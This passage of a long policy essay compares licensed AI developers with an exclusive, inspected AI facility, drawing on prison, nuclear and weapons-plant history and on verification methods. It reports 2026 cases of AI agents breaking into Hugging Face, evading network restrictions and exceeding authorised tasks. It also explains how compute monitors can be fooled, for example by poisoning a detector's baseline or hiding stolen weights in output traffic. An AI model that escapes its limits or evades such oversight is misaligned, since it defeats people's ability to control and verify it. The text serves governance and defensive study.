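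Hart and colleagues make a related point about armed forces. A government that suspects a general of planning treason can dismiss him at once. If a private company held the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. In this respect, an AI cluster is more like an arsenal than a prison, because a single misuse could do great damage before any court had ruled. A licence could narrow the difference by letting officials halt a run and replace the managers without proving fault. But the more such powers the regulator takes, the more the licensee resembles a contractor in a public facility.

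Even a detailed licence is useless if nobody enforces it. In the 1990s, ESMOR won a contract to run a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service, partly by budgeting for low wages. It hired guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods and did not give them the training the contract required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues note that the immigration service had failed to use its powers.

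No systematic comparison of public and private prisons was found. A small comparison from Tennessee recorded 214 injuries over fifteen months in a private prison, against 21 and 51 in two state prisons. The state's report gave these numbers little weight because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. It rated all three prisons highly.

The model also assumes a government that acts in the public interest. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and find that politicians who take bribes will privatise too much, because they can get a larger bribe for a contract than for a warden's job, whereas politicians who reward supporters with public jobs will privatise too little.

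### Who breaks the rules more often

The prison example concerns shortcuts that no rule clearly forbids. Where rules do exist, public operators may be harder to punish than private ones for breaking them.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) gives several reasons to expect regulation to work less well on public agencies than on companies. A regulator can threaten to put a company out of business, but it can hardly close a city's only water utility, and a fine on a public agency falls on the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect. The agency must also win political support for the money that compliance costs, whereas a company can often pass the cost on to its customers. Agencies also have allies in the legislature who can help them avoid regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, lost a series of court decisions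 over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

To test the argument, they compared public and private facilities that do the same work under two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, 89% of them public. Their regressions controlled for differences in the facilities, past violations and enforcement, income and population in the surrounding county, and differences between states and years.

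| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of clean-air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air breach | 1% less likely | No |
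| Fine after a clean-air breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is roughly one percentage point. The clean-air gap is also not statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro include every type of facility. The monitoring result is probably the most relevant to AI. A water utility can exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but when it fails to take samples or report results on time, its management is usually at fault. An AI inspectorate would depend on the same kind of record-keeping.

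Most of the public facilities in the sample belong to towns and counties, which are very different from a national AI laboratory and, if anything, easier to regulate. Konisky and Teodoro observe that the Environmental Protection Agency could not threaten to put the US Navy out of business. A country's only lawful large cluster would be similarly hard to close, especially if hospitals and other public services ran on it. A legislature could also cut the facility's budget by $10 million, and its manager might then dismiss the monitoring engineers even without a profit motive.

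These findings do not refute Hart and colleagues, whose argument concerns conduct the rules do not cover. Together, the two studies suggest that a public operator is better placed than a private licensee to avoid harmful cost-cutting that the rules could not specify, but worse at complying with explicit conditions. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions stronger incentives and more assistance for public agencies as alternatives to privatisation.

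### Reactors with a stronger profit motive

Nuclear power offers a test in an industry where accidents can be catastrophic. From the late 1990s, as many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, independent power producers bought almost half of the country's 103 reactors, according to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same period at the reactors that were not sold. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry.

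Most of the sellers were already investor-owned, so the sales were largely not privatisations. In American usage, a "public utility" is often a private company whose prices the state regulates. Hausman's study therefore shows what happened when private operators gained a stronger motive to make money, and does not directly compare public and private ownership.

Hausman found that the plants became safer and generated more electricity under the new owners, although some policymakers had feared that these owners would neglect safety. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

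Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor earned large profits in a competitive market, so an incident that shut it down was expensive for its owner. Utilities under price regulation could recover their costs from customers and had less to lose. On this account, the threat of a costly shutdown, which also appeared in the earlier example, generally made owners more careful. She stresses that this effect depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and that it might not hold at a plant that is about to shut anyway.

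Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned reactor shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors of method. The benefit of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal, in *Comment*. The safer reading is that a stronger profit motive did no measurable harm under close regulation, and perhaps did some good.

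This result is less reassuring for AI than for nuclear power, because a licensee's interest in avoiding outages would protect the public from a smaller share of the possible accidents. A fault in a reactor often shuts it down, and the owner starts losing money immediately. An AI cluster keeps running after a thief copies a model, and a model that behaves badly only after release may have earned a good deal by then. The nuclear data also leave out the worst accidents, since Hausman could measure only minor events and had to presume that they rise and fall with the risk of a disaster.

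### From monopoly to licences

The United States has already moved one dangerous technology, the nuclear reactor, from an exclusively public system to a licensed one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, and barred companies from owning reactors. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private firms build reactors for peaceful purposes under licence from the Commission.

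The Commission now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes a close alliance between the Commission, the electricity companies and the congressional committee that oversaw both. Critics accused the Commission of hiding its engineers' doubts about emergency cooling systems and of intimidating staff who voiced them. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Commission had not properly complied with a new environmental law, and the Commission stopped licensing reactors for 18 months while it changed its procedures.

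The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the Atomic Energy Commission's work between two agencies. One, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over the development of nuclear power, and the other, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the safety regulator (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). The regulator opened in 1975.

Scrutiny had already become stricter by then. According to Benson, reactors that received their operating licences before the 1971 ruling had waited 21 months on average, while those under review at the time of the ruling waited 46. He also finds that, after allowing for a reactor's age and technical design, a 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents later reported each month. Benson warns that his data cannot establish cause and effect, but the pattern is consistent with demanding regulators making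 plants safer.

Much of the pressure for this scrutiny came from outside the system, from courts, state governments, campaigners and dissenting engineers. An exclusive AI facility would face fewer such critics if secrecy kept the evidence from them. A government can also be compromised as a regulator without owning the plants, as the Commission was by its mission to make the industry succeed.

### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

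The licensing system did not cover the plants that made nuclear weapons. Contractors continued to run them under the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy. For decades the department that ordered the warheads also set and enforced most of the plants' safety rules.

The results were often bad. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State, which General Electric ran for the Commission, deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living nearby learned of it only in 1986. At Rocky Flats near Denver, where Dow Chemical and then Rockwell International made plutonium parts for warheads, a fire in 1957 sent plutonium into the air. The Department of Energy long held that hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a federal court in Tennessee ruled otherwise in 1984. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats in 1989, and in 1992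 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. Cleaning up the site cost the government about $7 billion. Konisky and Teodoro describe the remaining clean-up from past government activities as immense.

Hart and colleagues' theory explains part of this record. The contractors held residual control while their contracts lasted, so public ownership of the site did not by itself remove a private operator's incentives. But pocketing savings is a poor explanation for the contractors' conduct, because the government reimbursed most of the plants' costs and indemnified the operators against nuclear accidents. The pressure to hurry came largely from the government, which wanted warheads to keep ahead of the Soviet Union, and no independent body had the authority to tell it to slow down.

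Congress voted in 1974 to separate the promotion of civil nuclear power from its regulation, but it did not create an outside safety body for the government's nuclear weapons plants until 1988. That body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, can investigate and make recommendations, but the Secretary of Energy may reject them.

The comparison between the two systems is imperfect because making plutonium parts differs from generating electricity, and wartime habits of secrecy lasted longer in the weapons plants. It still suggests that separating the operator from the regulator matters more than who owns the site. A state that ran an exclusive AI facility would need a separate authority with its own experts and the power to stop a run. That authority should probably answer to a different minister. A government that held shares in a licensed developer would have a milder form of the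 same conflict of interest.

### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, leading AI developers slowed down although no law required it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

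OpenAI paused again in September, this time suspending training and tool use more broadly for its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the decision to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training. The company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

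These decisions delayed the companies and presumably cost them money, and they are evidence against the view that a private developer will always press on. They also fit Hausman's explanation of the reactors, because a company whose systems have just attacked a stranger's computers has to worry about customers, investors and investigators. The cut in monitoring from the earlier example is different because it would cause no visible incident in most years, and a company could make it without anyone outside noticing.

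The companies also decided for themselves when to pause and resume, and competition limited how long they could wait. Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its revised policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The disadvantage of pausing while rivals continue is the safety tax that Hausenloy and colleagues describe. A licensing authority could remove much of it without public ownership by ordering every developer to pause at once.

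A ​public operator would pause only if its government wanted it to, and the US government showed little sign of wanting a pause. In September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The manager of a state-run facility would have worked for Trump, so he probably would not have paused for longer than OpenAI did and might not have paused at all.

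A single president's remarks are limited evidence, and a state that had adopted a tool-only regime would already have accepted slower progress, which the United States had not. Rivalry had not ruled out all cooperation either, since the American and Chinese governments agreed that month to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). But the weapons plants show how a public operator behaves when its government believes it is in a race, and one aim of Belfield's plan for an allied partnership is a lead over rivals. Abolishing profit would not remove the motive to get ahead. That motive would be weaker in a facility that the main rivals ran together, because rushing the work there would not give any of them a lead over the others.

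## How exclusivity changes what inspectors must check

Rivals that jointly run one facility still need to know that none of them has another at home. Nuclear planners faced the same problem in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of American consultants concluded that an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work would make cheating much easier to detect. Some of their reasoning also holds for AI clusters.

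### The Acheson–Lilienthal argument

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, advised a State Department committee that Dean Acheson chaired. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, and their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They set out to design an inspection system that could enforce a ban on atomic weapons, and ended by unanimously rejecting inspection as the main safeguard. Their argument runs as follows:

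1. Peaceful and military nuclear work are identical for much of their course. Whether a plant is lawful therefore depends largely on what its operator means to do with the product.
2. Outside inspectors cannot reliably establish this. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and to know the technology as well as operators who might be hiding new methods from them.
3. As long as nations run such plants themselves, they will suspect one another, and suspicion is a reason to start a secret programme.
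4. A treaty can separate dangerous activities from safe ones, although the line will not be perfectly sharp and will have to move as the technology changes.
5. If only an international authority may carry out the dangerous activities, anyone else who does so breaks the treaty, whatever the purpose.

Exclusivity would let inspectors look for forbidden plants instead of forbidden uses. If nations were free to mine uranium for peaceful ends, inspectors would have to track the ore from every mine. Under a monopoly, the opening of a national mine would itself be a "red light." Barnard and colleagues thought it much easier to detect a forbidden plant than the misuse of a lawful one.

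They also doubted that an inspectorate could find the people it needed. They cited an estimate that a single nationally operated uranium enrichment plant would require 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Good scientists would not want such a job, and the host country would resent the inspectors. An authority that did its own research and ran its own plants could attract better people, and they would learn about new methods early enough to know what to look for.

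The plan still required some inspection. The authority would survey the world's uranium deposits and visit the safer reactors it licensed to national operators. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government for access. The United States proposed a version of the plan to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union did not accept it, so the argument has never been tested in practice.

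### From uranium mines to clusters

A cluster that exceeds the concentration limit and sits outside the exclusive facility is the AI counterpart of the forbidden mine. An inspector who finds 20,000 linked chips in a warehouse does not need to determine what they were computing, because the cluster itself is a violation.

Inspectors must find every large cluster under either licensing or exclusivity, and an unauthorized one is a clear violation in both cases. Under licensing, they must also check what each licensed cluster runs, because the same chips could serve a medical model one day and train a forbidden general model the next. Exclusivity limits this second task to the permitted facilities.

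Exclusivity changes what inspectors must check only if the law reserves the hardware itself for the permitted facilities. The MAGIC consortium would have a monopoly only on large training runs, so finding a large private cluster would not prove a violation, and inspectors would still have to check what it was running. Few plans go further than MAGIC. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities.

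### Two hundred licensed sites

Suppose that a licensed market has 200 large sites and that one of them is secretly training a forbidden model. Inspectors have a workload check that catches a violation half the time and wrongly flags 2% of compliant sites. One round of checks gives, on average:

- 1 violating site × 0.5 = 0.5 correct alarms
- 199 compliant sites × 0.02 = 3.98 false alarms
- 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3.98) ≈ 11%

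About 11% of alarms would be correct. In each round, inspectors would investigate about four innocent companies and still have only a 50% chance of flagging the guilty one. A government that wanted to protect a guilty company could point out that most alarms are false.

Checking more often has limited benefit. Five rounds of checks would have a 97% chance of flagging the violator at least once, but would also produce about 20 false alarms. If inspectors acted only when a site failed twice in a row, they would be right 76% of the time, but two consecutive checks would catch the violator only 25% of the time. These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a compliant site with an unusual workload would probably look unusual again the next day.

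Lowering the check's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help more. Then 72% of alarms would be correct, even if the check still missed half of all violations.

The 50% figure is invented, but it is not unreasonably low for an operator trying to hide. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reviews two 2026 experiments that used a chip's electrical current or built-in measurements to recognise training. The classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary use. Against one form of disguise they had not learned to recognise, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment raised detection back to at least 98%.

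Under exclusivity, the 200 sites would have closed, shrunk below the limit or moved into the facility. An inspector might still suspect the wrong building, but one visit would usually reveal the mistake. The MIRI team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), points out that anyone inside a data centre can tell at once that it is one. Counting the chips takes longer but does not require access to the owner's models or data.

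### The search for undeclared clusters

Both systems depend on finding undeclared clusters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be discovered. Even perfect checks inside known sites would therefore be worth little if a state could easily build a secret one.

Large sites are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few ordinary buildings of that size have such equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. In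 one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that size.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A site that draws a tenth of a megawatt is one of millions of commercial customers.

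Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 chips or more if the owner doesn't try to hide them. If the owner does try, they cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

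A legislature might therefore adopt a lower limit than inspectors could enforce by searching. In the earlier example, nobody was allowed to link more than 1,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips might escape notice, and at 40% utilisation it would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in nine and a half months.

Sales records can help inspectors account for most advanced AI chips. Of 20.2 million produced, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, still enough to fill a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 each.

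New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, only three companies make the specialized memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Belfield notes that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, where each type of controlled equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement. The MIRI team's draft adds that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

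Exclusivity should make tracking chips somewhat easier, because only one kind of customer could lawfully receive a very large shipment. In a licensed market where 200 companies ordered chips by the tens of thousands, a diverted shipment would be harder to notice. The advantage is smaller for chips that go to lawful sites below the limit, since somebody could collect those a few hundred at a time.

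People may reveal activity that satellites don't detect. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work among their six layers of verification. These three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### Checks inside the facility

Workload checks are in one respect harder at an exclusive facility than at a licensed site. If a licence covers only inference, any large training run at the site is a violation. The exclusive facility is allowed to train large models, so inspectors must determine which model it is training, on what data and with how much compute.

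According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm that the operator's declared jobs are what it claims and obey the rules, and that those jobs account for all the computing the site has done. The remaining three of their six verification layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. They expect that a capable state could get around all three until engineers have done much more research.

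Resident multinational staff are therefore the most practical safeguard at present. People from several member states would work in the building, with the right to enter any room and see the job schedule. A secret run would need accomplices, and in a facility that rivals share, some of them would have to come from countries that stood to lose from it. Barnard and colleagues wanted the inspectors to be working scientists and engineers, who would notice more than auditors and could offer useful advice during inspections.

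That recommendation conflicts with the later history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated an industry it was also supposed to promote. An inspector whose next promotion depends on the success of a training run has a reason to overlook problems with it. As a compromise, inspectors could rotate through the research teams while a separate body employs and promotes them.

Shared logs would let states that are not present check the operator's account later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that captures all the data entering and leaving a data centre, timestamps it, and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator can keep the data private until the inspectors ask about a certain afternoon. The operator must then show that its declared jobs match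 the recorded traffic. The method is meant to show that the list of jobs is complete, but it does not establish whether those jobs were permitted.

**Tamper-evident devices** protect the instruments that inspectors leave behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses cameras built to resist tampering, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) found that data centres cannot buy them commercially. The best commercial substitute it identified has security chips and digital certificates, but the available documents did not confirm that it stamps recordings with a time and place.

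AI chips can also contain a protected area that certifies what the chip has run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing versions could not yet cover a job spread over several chips. These versions are therefore of little use for certifying a large training run, which uses hundreds or thousands of chips.

**Repeating sampled computations** tests whether the operator's records are true. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a method for doing this for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. The operator saves intermediate results during the work and hands over their hashes. The checker later picks certain steps and layers of the model, has a protected processor recalculate them, and compares the results with the record. The operator does not know in advance which parts will be checked, so it has to keep honest records of all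 of them.

A random sample is good at finding large deceptions. If the operator has falsified 1% of the steps, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If it has falsified only one step in 10,000, the chance is about 3%. Baker and colleagues also list recognising code and data designed to pass the repeat test as an unsolved problem for all such methods. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected the stronger methods of this kind to take at least two years to develop.

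**Power sensors** need no access to the operator's data. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of a single H200, a somewhat newer chip than the H100, and trained a detector on the current the chip drew while answering queries or idling. The detector flagged anything that differed from those patterns. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which he had hidden training among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

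The result is encouraging but comes from a small test. Kimpson used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the chip was active for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. He did not test the detector against an operator that adapted its disguise to it. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless.

The detector's reliability depends on the recordings used to define normal work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every instance of one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. He recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the detector with work they know is forbidden.

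This weakness matters more in an exclusive facility than in a licensed site that only runs inference. Because training is lawful in an exclusive facility, the recordings of normal work from which the detector learns must include it. In Kimpson's experiment, once one kind of training made up 7% of the recordings, the detector no longer flagged other training of the same kind. An exclusive facility could avoid this problem by keeping training and inference in separate halls. Inspectors could then monitor the inference hall with sensors and rely on logs and repeated computations in the training hall.

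Inspectors on site can have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes known facilities controllable. It would be easier to carry out at one site than at 200, but more disruptive.

### When the operator is a closed state

The 1946 argument supports a multinational facility much better than a state-run one. Barnard and colleagues objected to national governments running dangerous plants, as well as to companies running them under those governments' control. If China closed its private clusters and opened a state-run facility, Chinese inspectors would have an easier job, but American inspectors would still have to find out what the facility was running.

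Inspectors would at least have fewer places to check. Suppose that five states have one facility each and that one of the five is cheating. With the same workload check as before, a round would produce on average 0.5 correct alarms and 0.08 false ones, so 86% of alarms would be correct. But the check may not work as well on a government. A state can classify the building as a military secret, delay inspectors at the border and imprison an employee who talks to them. If this cut the chance of catching a violation from 50% to 10%, only 56% of alarms would be correct, and inspectors would miss nine violations out of ten.

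A private company can't do most of these things. Its own government can search it, and its staff can resign and speak to a journalist. In a country with independent courts and a free press, replacing private clusters with a state-run facility could therefore make inspection harder. The American weapons plants, for example, long escaped outside scrutiny.

The objection is weaker in a closed state, where a private licensee offers foreign inspectors little more than a public operator would. The company's employees are subject to the same police, and the government can order the company to cooperate in a secret project. Baker and colleagues consider protecting whistleblowers from their own state a problem in either case. Foreign resident staff would be a better safeguard than private ownership, provided the host state could not send them home without alerting other countries.

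### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the standard example of a state that cheated while inspectors were visiting. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

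One of Iraq's main methods of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then largely abandoned. Few foreign experts expected anyone to revive it. Barnard and colleagues had warned that inspectors cannot look intelligently for a factory whose principle they have never heard of. The inspectors in Iraq did not look for electromagnetic separation even though they knew of the method.

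The case partly supports exclusivity. Iraq could lawfully own a nuclear research centre, so its scientists, imports and guarded buildings did not by themselves show that anything was wrong. Under the 1946 plan, any enrichment plant in Iraqi hands would have been a violation, and Iraq would have had fewer innocent explanations for its equipment.

Exclusivity would make any other large AI cluster illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it, and a known site is a good place to hide one. A permitted facility will have heavy power lines, large cooling plants and regular deliveries of chips, so an undeclared hall next door would change little in satellite images. The host state might also refuse entry to that hall because it lay outside the facility. Inspectors would need the right to enter neighbouring buildings and to measure all the power that reached the area. The IAEA drew a similar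 lesson from Iraq, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives it more information and access to more places in states that accept the agreement.

A licensed market would have the same weakness at many more sites, since each of the 200 would provide cover of this kind.

### Many small sites

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan left small research reactors under national control because even a dozen of them could not yield enough material for a bomb. It also allowed national power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which a government could not use in weapons without difficult further processing. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state seizing the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

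Small clusters can be dangerous because their owners can make them work together. A hundred lawful sites with 1,000 chips each contain as much hardware as one forbidden cluster of 100,000 chips. Slow connections between the sites waste some of the combined capacity, but Scher and Thiergart expect methods for training across several sites to improve. They therefore doubt that a treaty could safely exempt data centres with a few hundred or a few thousand chips from monitoring.

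The law could forbid small sites to train a model jointly, but each site would then be lawful and only its use could be unlawful, which is the situation that exclusivity was supposed to end. If half of the 20.2 million advanced chips stayed outside the facility in groups of 1,000, inspectors would have about 10,000 sites to check, and a false-alarm rate of 2% would send them to 200 innocent owners in every round. They would be worse off than in a licensed market with 200 large sites.

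A legislature could avoid this by limiting the total number of chips that one owner may hold, wherever they are. Inspectors could enforce the limit by counting chips, although they would have to watch for owners who hid their holdings under several company names. But no private company could then run a large AI service, even from scattered sites. Most inference would have to move into the exclusive facility, which would give it a much broader monopoly for the sake of easier inspection.

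### Better algorithms

Progress in algorithms makes the limit less effective over time, even if nobody spreads a training run over several sites. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate used earlier for MAGIC's cap. The table gives the number of H100-class chips, at 40% utilisation, needed to train an equally capable system in 30 days.

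| Years from now | Chips needed | Likely to be found from outside if nobody hides it | Above a limit of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 32,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 11,000 | Just | Yes |
| 3 | 3,600 | Doubtful | Yes |
| 4 | 1,200 | Doubtful | Yes |
| 5 | 400 | No | No |

The cluster would stop being reliably detectable soon after the second year and become entirely lawful during the fifth. If algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, the first change would come after a little over three years and the second after six to seven. Faster chips would make both happen sooner, because the same computing power would fit into a smaller building.

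A regulator could lower the limit over time, as MAGIC would lower its cap. To keep the forbidden run as slow as it was at the start, the regulator would have to cut the limit from 1,000 chips to 37 after three years and to 4 after five. By then the rule would apply to single servers, which inspectors could not find from outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion after examining the control of known facilities, the tracking of new chips and the search for hidden ones. They find that the search fails first as the necessary compute falls. Belfield likewise concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced.

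Neither exclusivity nor licensing prevents this. But inspectors do not have to search for chips that are already in a monitored building, so if a government moved its country's chips into the facility in the first two years, inspectors would have far fewer to look for in the fifth. A licensed market could get part of this benefit by registering and monitoring every chip from the start, but inspectors would have to watch the chips in hundreds of places.

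## Protecting one concentrated facility

Moving a country's chips into one building makes work easier for inspectors, but also for thieves and attackers, who then need only one target. The facility faces four dangers, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others:

- Outsiders may steal a model by copying its parameters, also known as its weights.
- An insider may carry out a model or the knowledge of how to build one.
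- An AI system in the facility may reach outside computers without permission.
- An enemy may destroy the building, or the host state may seize it.

### One site or ten

Suppose a licensed market has ten large sites, each with a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A single exclusive facility would attract more determined attackers, so suppose its yearly chance is 5%.

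| | Ten sites at 2% each | One site at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 18% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one breach in ten years | 87% | 40% |
| Share of all hardware lost in an average year, if every breach destroys the site | 2% | 5% |

If each of the ten sites holds an equally dangerous model, the single site is safer from theft, because one stolen copy is enough to do the harm. But one successful attack on the single site would destroy everything, so it would have to reduce its own risk of destruction to 2% to match the ten sites.

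If the sites' risks were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 0.02^10, or about one in 10^17. That is implausibly low, because the sites would buy the same chips, run much of the same software and hire one another's engineers. If half of each site's risk came from a shared flaw that exposed all ten at once, the chance of at least one breach in a year would fall to 11%, but the chance of losing all ten would rise to 1%.

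Attackers also adapt, and a spy agency that fails at one company can send the same team to the next. In a study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) estimated the odds that a single operation succeeds and noted that repeated attempts raise those odds. The 2% and 5% figures are invented, and no public record of such breaches is good enough to supply real ones.

### RAND's levels and MAGIC's measures

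RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. It focused on weights because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Its five security levels rank defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
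|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, describes the attacker that defines SL5, the top security level. The attacker is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. If one facility held the only advanced models that anyone could lawfully build, a state outside the agreement might well think an attack on it worth that much, so the facility should plan for SL5.

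Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC off the internet and protect it with specialised encrypted hardware, biometric locks and patrols. Scientists would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each would know only part of the project. They would face prison for disclosing secrets, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar projects after they left.

Thiergart and colleagues describe in more detail how isolation might work. Their network has no outside connection and keeps the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves". An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and signed, critical operations need two people, and a physical limit on outgoing data makes a large file slow to steal. The 90-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 180 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the enclave could send out only one gigabyte a day, a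 thief would need about six months to copy it.

That defence works for a laboratory that only trains models, but not for one that also serves the public. The service for 100 million users described earlier processed 10^12 tokens a day. If a tenth of those tokens were output, at about four bytes per token, the facility would send out 400 gigabytes a day, more than twice the size of the model. A thief who could hide the model's weights in 1% of this traffic would have the whole model in 45 days.

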